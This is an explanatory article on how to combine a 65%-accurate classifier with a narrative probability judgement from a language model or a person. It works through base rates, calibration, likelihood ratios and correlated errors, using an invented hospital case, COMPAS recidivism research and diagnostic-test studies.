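# How much weight to give a statistical model that is right about 65% of the time when a language model or a person has also judged the case

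## The decision and its two inputs

A forecast about a single case, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will get worse, usually comes from a statistical model or from someone's judgment. A statistical model predicts from a few recorded facts about the case, using the pattern of outcomes in many earlier cases. A person can read the file, talk to the people involved and form an opinion, and language models can now do this kind of reading too. Researchers have argued since the 1920s over whether statistical models or people predict better. Someone who already has both a statistical prediction and an opinion must decide how much weight to give each, which is harder when the statistical model has a modest record, such as being right about 65% of the time.

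In this invented example, a hospital must decide whether to keep a patient overnight or send them home. Of patients like this one, 20% deteriorate during the night, meaning that they become ill enough to need urgent treatment. The hospital uses a classifier, a statistical model that sorts patients into "will deteriorate" and "will not". The classifier is right 65% of the time, and it flags this patient as one who will deteriorate. A language model that has not seen the flag reads the clinical notes and the family's account of the past few days, and estimates a 40% chance of deterioration. A probability that a person or a language model estimates from the details of a case is called a narrative judgement.

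This patient's chance of deteriorating depends on the 20%, the classifier's 65% accuracy, and how many of its errors are false alarms rather than missed cases, so it is not simply 65%.

### What each input has to go on

Hospitals already use simpler tools similar to this classifier. Early warning scores add up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and a high total prompts a closer look. NEWS2, the standard score for adults in England's National Health Service, uses only vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that it leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. Two patients with the same readings get the same score, even if one has been walking the corridor and the other can't sit up.

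A statistical model uses less detail about each case than a person or a language model can, but it can be tested on many more cases. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters, far more than any doctor has in a career. We can say that a model is right 65% of the time only because someone checked its predictions against what happened.

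The narrative judgement has the opposite strengths. Clinical notes hold observations and reasoning that never reach the coded fields of a hospital record, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026). The family may also know something that nobody wrote down. Erin Mills, Simon Craig and their colleagues had staff at an Australian hospital ask parents, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" at every vital-signs check. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat* reports that the children of worried parents were about four times as likely to need intensive care, and that the parents' worry signalled serious illness even when the vital signs looked normal. The study covered 73,845 emergency visits, and Monash Health's *Trust the parents* adds that parents' concern had a stronger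 link to intensive care than any abnormal vital sign did. A parent who watches a child every day may be a better witness than an adult patient's relatives, but a score that omits the family's worry still leaves out a lot of information.

Usually nobody has kept count of how often the narrative judgement is wrong. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complained that practitioners make grave decisions every day without tracking how often they are right, although this would take little more than a clerk and a few hundred cases. Memory is a poor substitute because people remember their hits better than their misses. The language model in the hospital has no such record either. Its 40% may be excellent or worthless, and only its results on past cases could show which, not the notes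 or the fluency of its explanation.

The closest real counterpart to the invented case is a study from Rome. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five early warning scores with the urgency category that a trained nurse gave each patient on arrival, across 361,927 adult emergency visits. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died or went to intensive care within 24 hours had a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient who did neither. Random guessing would get 0.5. The best early warning score got 0.875 and the nurses got 0.872, which is effectively a tie. The nurses could draw on what ambulance crews and carers told them, how ill the patient looked and whether the patient seemed to be getting better or worse, none of which a single set of vital signs captures.

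Two details make this study harder to treat as a comparison of separate sources. The nurses beat every score at predicting intensive care, but they lost to four of the five at predicting death. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that a nurse's rating can help to bring about the admission it predicts, in which case some of the nurses' success came from influencing the outcome. The nurses also took the vital signs themselves, so both inputs drew partly on the same facts. The same overlap occurs in the invented hospital if the notes mention a racing pulse and the classifier also uses the pulse. The flag and the 40% are then partly the same evidence counted twice.

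Grove and Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining them. Both the classifier and the reader can use numbers and impressions. A formula can include a nurse's impression if someone records it as a rating. The parents' worry about their child became a variable in the same way, once staff began to ask about it and write down the answer. A doctor can also weigh laboratory values without a formula.

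### The terms

The base rate is how often the outcome occurs among all cases of the kind considered. If 200 of the last 1,000 patients of that kind deteriorated, the base rate is 20%. The figure depends on how the group is defined. Grove and Meehl used Meehl's own chance of dying within the year as an example. Insurers have a solid figure for white men aged 75. The figure rises if the group includes only those with his damaged heart valve, falls if they also walk five miles a day as he did, and rises again if they also have his enlarged heart chamber. Each figure is correct for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a stable figure, but groups shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 groups, so a hospital with 10,000 past patients would have about ten in each on average.

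The invented 20% is much higher than the 1.17% that Bonadia and colleagues found for death or intensive care in Rome because it covers patients whom staff are already thinking of keeping, and it counts a milder outcome. The Rome figure leaves out some groups, such as trauma patients and people discharged within 24 hours, but nurses still rated 68% of the visits it covers as non-urgent.

The 40% is a probability forecast, a number between 0% and 100%, while a classifier's flag is only a yes or a no. If a classifier flags every patient whose computed risk is above 50%, a patient at 51% and a patient at 95% get the same flag. Many classifiers compute a probability internally, and a hospital should ask for it if it is available.

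Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the language model gives 50 patients a 40% chance of deteriorating and 20 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 do, the actual rate is 20%, the same as the base rate, and the model's reading has added nothing for these patients. A forecaster who answers 20% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two patients apart. Discrimination is the ability to tell patients who will deteriorate from those who won't, and the Roman nurses and the best score tied on it.

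The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not", averaged over many cases, and lower is better. If the patient with the 40% forecast deteriorates, the gap is 0.6 and the score 0.36; if not, the gap is 0.4 and the score 0.16. A useful benchmark is the score from forecasting the base rate every time. If the base rate is 20%, that scores 0.64 on the one patient in five who deteriorates and 0.04 on each of the others, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster with a higher average would do better to give the base rate instead. The benchmark changes with the base rate, and at Rome's 1.17% it is about 0.012, so a very low Brier score can show little skill. Bonadia and colleagues found the lowest score for the nurses but treated the differences, in the third decimal place, as too small to matter.

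The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1−p), where p is the probability that it happens. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 1 to 4 (0.25) | −1.39 |
| Narrative judgement | 40% | 2 to 3 (0.67) | −0.41 |
| An even chance | 50% | 1 to 1 (1.00) | 0 |

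Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. The scale also corrects a distortion in percentages, which understate changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41 in log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.50. The second step is larger because it cuts the chance of being wrong from about one in nine to one in a hundred. On this scale, the distance from the base rate to the narrative judgement is 0.98.

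### Three meanings of "weight"

People who ask how much weight the classifier should get may mean its coefficient in a formula, how far it moves the estimate, or how often its verdict prevails. An input can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

A coefficient is the number by which a formula multiplies an input. Suppose a hospital averages two forecasts, giving model A a coefficient of 0.8 and model B a coefficient of 0.2. If A's forecasts all lie between 18% and 22%, while B's range from 5% to 85%, then A can shift the average by at most 3.2 percentage points and B by 16. B can shift the average five times as far as A, despite having a quarter of its coefficient, because B's forecasts vary much more.

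*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that equal weights in a league table need not give equal influence. In its example, a dean scores staff on publications, teaching and administration and gives each a weight of one third. If publication scores vary much more than the others (a variance of 7 against 1 and 1), publications account for 78% of the variation in the final score and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6%, but its own variances give one ninth.) Putting all three on the same scale does not fully equalise their influence. If teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has nearly three times the influence of publications, still at equal weights. This matters for any pair of inputs that share information, because they reinforce each other in the total even if nobody intended it.

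Researchers usually measure the influence of advice by its "weight", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the advice. A doctor who starts at 20%, hears 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. If she had started at 40%, the advice would not have changed her answer, however much she respected it.

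The fitted coefficient on advice and the average share of the distance people move toward it can rank the same advisers differently. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, saw advice labelled as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and could then revise their forecasts. The formula that best reproduced the final forecasts gave the official AI the largest coefficient, 0.65, against 0.55 for each of the other two. The average share of the distance moved gave the reverse order, with 0.38 for the official AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The formula gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first guess, while the average treats rounds more evenly. The margins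 of error overlap heavily, so neither ranking is reliable, but the official AI's drop from 0.65 to 0.38 is due entirely to the choice of measure, because both figures come from the same people and rounds.

A verdict can have a positive weight and still never change a decision. For example, from 1958 to 1972 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community needed 12 votes out of 17 to pass a proposal from the Commission. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so their total was never 11 and Luxembourg's one vote could never change the outcome.

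Near a cut-off, a small shift in the estimate can change the decision. If a hospital kept every patient whose estimate was above 41%, a classifier that raised this patient's estimate from 40% to 42% would mean the patient was kept.

Luxembourg was also on the winning side quite often, which shows why agreement is a poor measure of influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this objection to studies that count how often people's decisions match an AI's advice, since people might have made the same decision without it. If the hospital keeps the patient, the decision agrees with the flag, but the family's account may have been the reason. A better measure is the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Measuring it requires recording the first answer before people see the advice.

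### The combiner

A combiner has to merge the flag, the 40% and the base rate into one estimate. It could be the doctor on duty, working in her head, or software that applies a fixed equation. It could also be the language model that read the notes, if someone gives it the flag and asks for a new number, but a model that reads cases well may not be good at merging these inputs.

Anyone can look up the coefficients of a formula. Grove and Meehl thought that people cannot choose the best weights and do not apply their own consistently. Nobody can observe the weight a doctor or a language model gives to evidence, so it has to be inferred from how far their judgment moves and how often they switch answers. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) estimated the weight that nine models kept on their own first leaning after receiving an outside answer. They separately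 measured how far the outside answer shifted the log-odds and how often the models adopted it. A consistent reasoner would keep a weight of 1 on its first leaning and add the new evidence to it, but on arithmetic problems the models kept weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

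## What 65% accuracy says and leaves out

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a classifier's yes or no was right. The hospital's classifier is right for 650 of every 1,000 patients and wrong for 350. Some of the 350 were flagged but stayed stable (false alarms), and the rest deteriorated without a flag (missed cases). Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so a doctor can't tell from it how likely a flagged patient is to deteriorate.

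Classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients they flag, and specificity, the share of stable patients they leave unflagged. At a base rate of 20%, 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate and 800 stay stable. Each of these three classifiers gets 650 of the 1,000 right.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags among the 200 who deteriorate | Flags among the 800 who stay stable | Chance of deterioration after a flag | Chance after no flag |
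|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 58.75% | 180 | 330 | 35% | 4% |
| Balanced | 65% | 65% | 130 | 280 | 32% | 12% |
| Uninformative | 25% | 75% | 50 | 200 | 20% | 20% |

The sensitive classifier flags 510 patients, and 180 of them, or 35%, deteriorate. Only 20 of the 490 patients it doesn't flag deteriorate. The balanced classifier's flags are right nearly as often, but the absence of a flag is less reassuring, because 12% of the patients it doesn't flag deteriorate. The uninformative classifier is no better than flagging every fourth patient, because it flags a quarter of the patients who deteriorate and a quarter of those who don't, which leaves a patient's chance of deteriorating at 20% with or without a flag.

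A classifier that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate, which beats all three. At this 20% base rate, accuracy equals 0.2 × sensitivity + 0.8 × specificity, so a point of specificity counts four times as much as a point of sensitivity. A hospital that cares most about missed cases would want a measure that gives sensitivity more weight than specificity.

The 65% does limit the probability that a flagged patient will deteriorate. The classifier makes 350 errors per 1,000 patients, and this probability is highest if all the errors are false alarms. The classifier then flags all 200 deteriorating patients and 350 stable ones, and 200 out of 550 is 36%. Replacing a false alarm with a missed case removes one wrong flag and one right flag, which lowers the percentage because fewer than half the flags are right. So the flag alone can't justify an estimate above 36%, which is less than the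 language model's 40%. This limit applies only if the 65% comes from a test group in which 20% of patients deteriorated. In a group where half did, a classifier could reach 65% by catching 30% of the deteriorating patients with no false alarms, and its flag would then be very strong evidence of deterioration.

The chance that a particular prediction is right therefore differs from the model's overall accuracy. The balanced classifier is right for 32% of the patients it flags and 88% of those it doesn't, which averages to 65% across all patients. A doctor who took 65% as each flagged patient's chance of deteriorating would expect about 267 of the 410 flagged patients to deteriorate, but only 130 do. Her forecasts would be badly calibrated even though the 65% accuracy figure is correct.

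### Accuracy at every cut-off

If a classifier computes a risk and flags everyone above a cut-off, its sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off. Lowering it catches more of the patients who deteriorate but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) measures how often a patient who deteriorates gets a higher rating than one who doesn't. The Roman nurses and the best early warning score tied on this measure.

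If a classifier gives only a yes-or-no flag and ties count as half, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. That gives 0.74 for the sensitive classifier, 0.65 for the balanced one and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the uninformative one. So the AUC distinguishes three classifiers that have the same accuracy. But it depends only on how a model ranks the patients. If a well-calibrated model halved every probability, its AUC would stay the same, but its probabilities would be badly calibrated.

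*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in criminal courts, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial risk tools. It adds that very few studies of such tools report calibration.

### How firm the 65% is

The 65% is an estimate from a limited number of cases, so the model's true accuracy may be higher or lower. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of p(1−p)/n, where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test cases. With 100 cases, the margin is about 9 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%. With 1,000 cases, it is about 3 points. The margin on sensitivity is wider because only the patients who deteriorate count towards it. If 20 out of 100 test patients deteriorate, a measured sensitivity of 65% is based on just those 20 and is uncertain by about 21 points either way.

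Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, showed the effect in the records of 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida. He drew 1,000 defendants at random as test cases, fitted a simple statistical model to the rest, measured its accuracy and repeated this 1,000 times. In 95% of the runs, the accuracy fell between 65.0% and 70.3%. The method and the records stayed the same, so the five-point spread came only from which defendants were drawn.

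The margin covers chance differences between samples of test cases from the same population. It doesn't cover the loss of accuracy when the classifier is used on a different population or in a later year, which is usually larger. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate who will return to prison. They trained two kinds of new model on releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on releases from 2019. The models were 76% and 78.5% accurate on the training cases, but about 64% accurate on the 2019 cases.

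Part of the drop came from a difference in base rates. For the later training years, Singh and Castillo could include only people who had already gone back to prison, because nobody yet knew who would stay out for the full five years. As a result, about 55% of their training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the 2019 releases. The models wrongly flagged 26% of the non-reoffenders in the training data and 43% to 47% of those released in 2019.

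On the same 2019 releases, RisCanvi itself was 71.5% accurate, well ahead of both new models, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been 71% accurate. RisCanvi reached its accuracy by flagging very few people, and it missed 84% of those who reoffended. The new models missed 12% and 17%.

### COMPAS, a real classifier with 65% accuracy

The 65% figure that researchers have argued over most is the accuracy of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. By 2018 it had scored more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It rates each defendant's risk from 1 to 10, and researchers usually treat a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

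*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, published by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in January 2018, compared COMPAS with ordinary people at predicting who would reoffend. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from the Florida records that ProPublica had collected and Bansak later reused. They recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants, covering age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. They earned a dollar, plus five more if they got more than 65% right.

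COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the defendants, and a single participant was right about 62% on average. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time. Dressel and Farid also fitted a rule that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that this rule reached 67% too. Dressel and Farid contrasted these two inputs with the 137 pieces of information that COMPAS collects. The tool's maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

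Dressel and Farid concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". But in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out that COMPAS had beaten the individual participants by a statistically significant margin. Only the pooled vote matched it, and a court can't poll 20 judges on every defendant. They also argued that the test had helped the participants, because the descriptions listed only facts that predict reoffending and the participants learned from feedback how to use them.

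Bansak found that individual participants' accuracies ranged from 38% to 80%, which he took as a warning against relying on any single person. But most of that spread could be luck. Each person judged only 50 cases, which is too few to show who judges well because the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Even if all 400 participants had a true accuracy of 62%, the luckiest would have scored around 82% and the unluckiest around 42%.

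Bansak also checked calibration. He took the share of the 20 participants who said "yes" as the group's probability for each defendant. These probabilities had a Brier score of 0.240. Forecasting the base rate for everyone would have scored about 0.25, so the group's probabilities were hardly better than a constant, even though the group was right two times in three. The participants were too often nearly unanimous about cases that were much less certain. A simple statistical model using the same seven facts scored better, between 0.203 and 0.222. Bansak acknowledged that Dressel and Farid had never offered the vote shares as probabilities. But anyone combining the group's opinion with another forecast would need a probability, and the vote share would be a misleading one.

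### What a corrected base rate did to the flag

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's Florida data. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years, but it applied that rule only to defendants who did not reoffend. As a result, the data included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Removing them changed some of COMPAS's figures a lot and others hardly at all.

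| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 45% | 36% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65% | 66% |
| Accuracy of always saying "no" | 55% | 64% |
| Chance that a flag is right | 61% | 52% |
| Chance that "no flag" is right | 69% | 76% |

Accuracy barely moved because COMPAS has similar sensitivity (about 63%) and specificity (about 68%), and a classifier whose two rates are similar is about equally accurate at any base rate. But a flag became much less reliable, and the tool's lead in accuracy over always saying "no" fell from ten percentage points to two. In the hospital, where the base rate is 20%, a flag from a tool with the same error rates would be right only 33% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity can often still apply in a place with a different base rate, as long as the cases are otherwise similar, but the chance that a flag is right has to be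 recalculated.

### Feedback, base rates and extra facts

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and then changed its conditions. Their 645 participants gave probabilities instead of a yes or no, and earned a bonus that depended on their Brier scores. Only some learned the outcome after each answer. Lin and colleagues also varied the base rate, partly by asking either about any new arrest or only about arrest for a violent crime, which is much rarer. The accuracies on the COMPAS defendants were as follows.

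| Question | Base rate | Always "no" | COMPAS | People with feedback | People without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 52% | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

The first row reproduces the 2018 result. In the second, people without feedback were far less accurate than COMPAS, and less accurate than someone who always said "no". They overestimated the risk even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this overestimation, since people who kept seeing that defendants had not been arrested became less inclined to predict arrest. The 89% for COMPAS is not impressive either, because always saying "no" would be just as accurate.

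A further test used two more groups of offenders, scored with another tool called the LSI-R, to see whether extra information improved predictions. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, while others saw descriptions covering ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The extra facts hardly improved the accuracy of either people or statistical models. Few offenders had a computed risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer was nearly always "no", whatever else the description contained.

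The statistical models did get better at ranking offenders by risk when they had more facts, but the people didn't. In a group with a 9% base rate, the half whom participants rated riskiest contained 58% of the eventual reoffenders, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% according to the LSI-R and 80% according to a model that Lin and colleagues fitted. If the hospital's language model reads long notes as these people read long descriptions, more detail will not improve its 40%. That would need testing, since the participants were untrained people reading standardised sentences.

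Feedback explains less of the lay people's good performance in 2018 than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi claim. Withholding it lowered participants' accuracy by only two points on the same defendants and the same question, though by 23 points when the outcome was rare. The near-even base rate and the short list of relevant facts in the 2018 test probably each helped at least as much as feedback. Judges and doctors rarely get either, and many never learn the outcome.

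### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two classifiers with 65% accuracy can be right about different people. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every case, and if their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 70% of cases. According to Dartmouth, COMPAS and the pooled participants gave the same answer for 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Because the answers were yes or no, exactly one of the two was right about each of the other 30.8%.

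- Both were right about 507 defendants.
- Both were wrong about 185.
- Only the participants were right about 163.
- Only COMPAS was right about 145.

When the two agreed, they were right 73% of the time, better than either managed alone. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed less often (in 55% of cases) and been right more often when they did (79% of the time). Both relied on age and criminal record, which led them to make many of the same mistakes.

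Singh and Castillo studied the same problem in 78 models for predicting return to prison, all built from the same data and about equally accurate, although the weights on particular facts varied a great deal. On average, two models agreed on 91% of prisoners. All 78 gave the same answer for about 70% of prisoners, and the disagreements were concentrated among people close to the cut-off. Earlier researchers had found more disagreement, including on the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because they had restricted them, for instance by requiring that a risk factor could never lower the score.

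For some prisoners near the cut-off, the verdict depends on which of 78 equally good models the prison uses. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models computes, because they think doubt should favour the person who bears the punishment. A hospital might well prefer the highest, since its patients suffer more from a missed case than from a false alarm. The patient in the example may also be a borderline case. If the classifier put the risk at 51% with a cut-off of 50%, an equally accurate classifier could easily have left the patient unflagged.

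### What to ask for

The hospital should ask the classifier's supplier for the full error table, which shows how many flagged and unflagged patients in the test deteriorated and how many of each stayed stable. These four counts give the sensitivity, the specificity, the base rate and the number of test cases. The hospital should also ask where and when the test took place, and whether the test patients were also used to build the classifier. If the supplier can offer only "65%", the classifier could be any of the three in the first table, and a doctor would treat the same flag very differently in each case.

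If the classifier computes a probability, the hospital should also ask for a calibration check that shows what share of past patients deteriorated at each level of computed risk. The doctor can then use the patient's computed risk instead of the flag.

The classifier and the language model also need to be tested on the same patients. If their accuracy was measured at different hospitals, a gap between them may reflect only a difference in base rates. The test also needs many cases. COMPAS and the pooled participants differed by 18 correct answers in 1,000, and they disagreed on 308 defendants. If a coin toss had decided which was right in each disagreement, a gap that size would still be common. The hospital could give the language model the notes of several hundred past patients and record its probability for each before showing it the classifier's flag. The notes must stop at the moment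 of the decision, because a later entry could reveal what happened that night.

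## How far the prediction should move the estimate

Suppose the supplier sends the full error table, and it shows that the hospital's classifier is the balanced one, with 65% sensitivity and 65% specificity. The classifier flags 65% of the patients who deteriorate and 35% of those who stay stable, so a flag is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who stay stable. This is the flag's likelihood ratio, which determines how far the flag should move an estimate.

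### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is simplest in odds. In the earlier table, the odds of deterioration are 200 to 800, or 0.25, among all 1,000 patients and 130 to 280, or 0.46, among those the classifier flags. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by 0.65/0.35.

This works for any evidence. If the bar stands for "given", then:

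- P(deteriorates | flag) = P(flag | deteriorates) × P(deteriorates) / P(flag)
- P(stable | flag) = P(flag | stable) × P(stable) / P(flag)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(flag) and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

When the statistical model does not flag a case, the likelihood ratio is 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. On the log-odds scale, a flag adds 0.62 and no flag subtracts 0.62, whatever the starting estimate.

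| Estimate before | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 20% | 32% | 12% |
| 40% | 55% | 26% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | 88% | 68% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% |

A flag justifies an estimate of 65% only for a patient who had a 50% chance before it. The language model's estimate for the patient in the example was 40%, so the flag raises it to 55%.

The doctor may find it odd that the combined estimate is higher than both the language model's 40% and the 32% rate at which flagged patients deteriorate. It is higher because both figures are well above the 20% base rate. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) gives a version of the rule that makes this easier to see. It multiplies the odds from the two sources and divides by the odds of the base rate, which both sources already include. Here that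 is 0.464 × 0.667 / 0.25 = 1.24, or 55%.

Their example is a woman called Carol, who is at home 40% of the time. The chance that she is at home is 60% after 6 pm, and also 60% when her dog isn't barking. When both conditions hold, it is 77%. If she were at home 60% of the time in general, neither fact would change the estimate from 60%.

The likelihood ratio of 1.86 applies to the balanced classifier, not to every classifier that is 65% accurate. A flag from the sensitive classifier has a ratio of 2.18 and would raise the 40% estimate to 59%, while no flag has a ratio of 0.17 and would lower it to 10%. The uninformative classifier has a ratio of 1 whether or not it flags the case, so the estimate stays at 40%.

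If the doctor has a well-calibrated computed risk instead of a flag, the likelihood ratio is the odds of that risk divided by the odds of the base rate. For a flagged patient with a computed risk of 25%, the ratio is 1.33, which raises the 40% estimate to 47%. For one with a computed risk of 45%, the ratio is 3.27, which raises the same 40% to 69%.

Doctors already use likelihood ratios to read some blood tests, and a 65% classifier is about as informative as a borderline result for ferritin, a protein that reflects the body's iron stores. Unbound Medicine's *Odds-Likelihood Ratios* lists the ratios for ferritin as evidence of iron-deficiency anaemia. A level of 35–44 micrograms per litre has a ratio of 1.83 and a level of 45–99 has a ratio of 0.54, almost the same as the ratios for the classifier's flag and its absence. A level of 15 or below has a ratio of about 52, which would take a 40%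 estimate to 97%.

### How many weak signals outweigh a strong one

If a senior doctor is right about 80% of patients who deteriorate and 80% of those who don't, her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or 1.39 in log-odds, more than twice the classifier's 0.62. If the patient's chance of deteriorating was 50% and she expects deterioration, the estimate rises to 80%. A contrary result from the 65% classifier lowers it to 68%, and contrary results from two independent 65% classifiers lower it to 54%. A third such result takes it below 50%, to 38%, because three times 0.62 is more than 1.39.

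The estimate also depends on the base rate. If 20% of patients deteriorate, the senior doctor's warning raises the estimate only to 50%, and a single contrary result from the 65% classifier then lowers it to 35%. The classifier can't cancel the doctor's evidence, but it can determine which side of a cut-off the patient falls on. With a cut-off of 50%, a flag from the classifier raises any patient whose estimate was between 35% and 50% above the cut-off, such as a patient at 40%.

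### Unrelated errors

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the language model's errors among patients with the same outcome, a condition called conditional independence. Among patients who deteriorate, the classifier must flag 65% of those the language model rated high and 65% of those it rated low. Among patients who stay stable, it must flag 35% of each group.

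The two inputs may still agree more often than chance, since both respond to how ill the patient is. Carol's dog barks less in the evening, but only because she is more often at home then. Once we know whether she is at home, knowing the time doesn't help us further predict the barking. Salinas and Stanford point out that there is no general shortcut without conditional independence. Someone has to collect cases that record both pieces of evidence and the outcome.

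The estimate can depend mostly on whether two judges' errors are assumed to be related. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%. If the AI only reproduced the doctor's reading, the chance is still 6.5%.

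The errors of real tests can be far from independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed 1,309 patients with bowel symptoms who took the same stool test for blood twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers. If the errors on the two tests were independent, at least one test would detect 99% of cancers. Together they detected 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first.

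False alarms also recurred. Of the 129 cancer-free patients with a positive first test, 63 (49%) had a positive second test. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect 9%. A positive first test had a likelihood ratio of about 9, but a second positive after it had a ratio of only about 1.8. Of the patients with two positive tests, 11% had cancer, compared with the roughly 39% we would expect if the tests were independent. The 1.8 is imprecise because there were only ten cancers, but there were enough false alarms to show that the second test added far less than the first.

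### Three ways in which the hospital's inputs can overlap

*The reader has already seen the classifier's variables.* For example, the notes may mention a racing pulse that the classifier also uses. Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. If the share is zero, the AI's likelihood ratio counts in full. As the share approaches one, the AI adds almost nothing, however accurate it is on its own. They also argue that the share stays roughly constant as an AI improves, because a better AI drawing on the same facts picks up familiar and new ones in the same proportion. A more accurate classifier built from the same vital signs would then still overlap with the notes about as much.

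Seeing the AI's output would never worsen the decisions of a person who combined the two sources perfectly, but Amin and colleagues show that it can for someone who treats overlapping sources as independent. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes this person's decisions worse because double counting does more harm than the new information does good. When the overlap is high, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

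*The reader has already seen the classifier's output.* The 40% then includes the flag, and applying the flag again counts it twice. A reader who started at 26% and gave the flag its full weight would already be at 40%, and the estimate should stay there. The language model in the example has not seen the flag, but a nurse who saw it may have written "high risk, watch closely" in the notes that the model reads. The hospital can check whether staff wrote the notes before or after the alert.

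*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. To keep the predictions from influencing the unaided readings, some radiologists read every patient under both conditions at least two weeks apart, so that they would not remember the AI's figure, and others always gave their own reading first. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they also treated its predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI and the radiologist agree, the first mistake moves the estimate too little and the second moves it too much, but the two don't necessarily cancel out.

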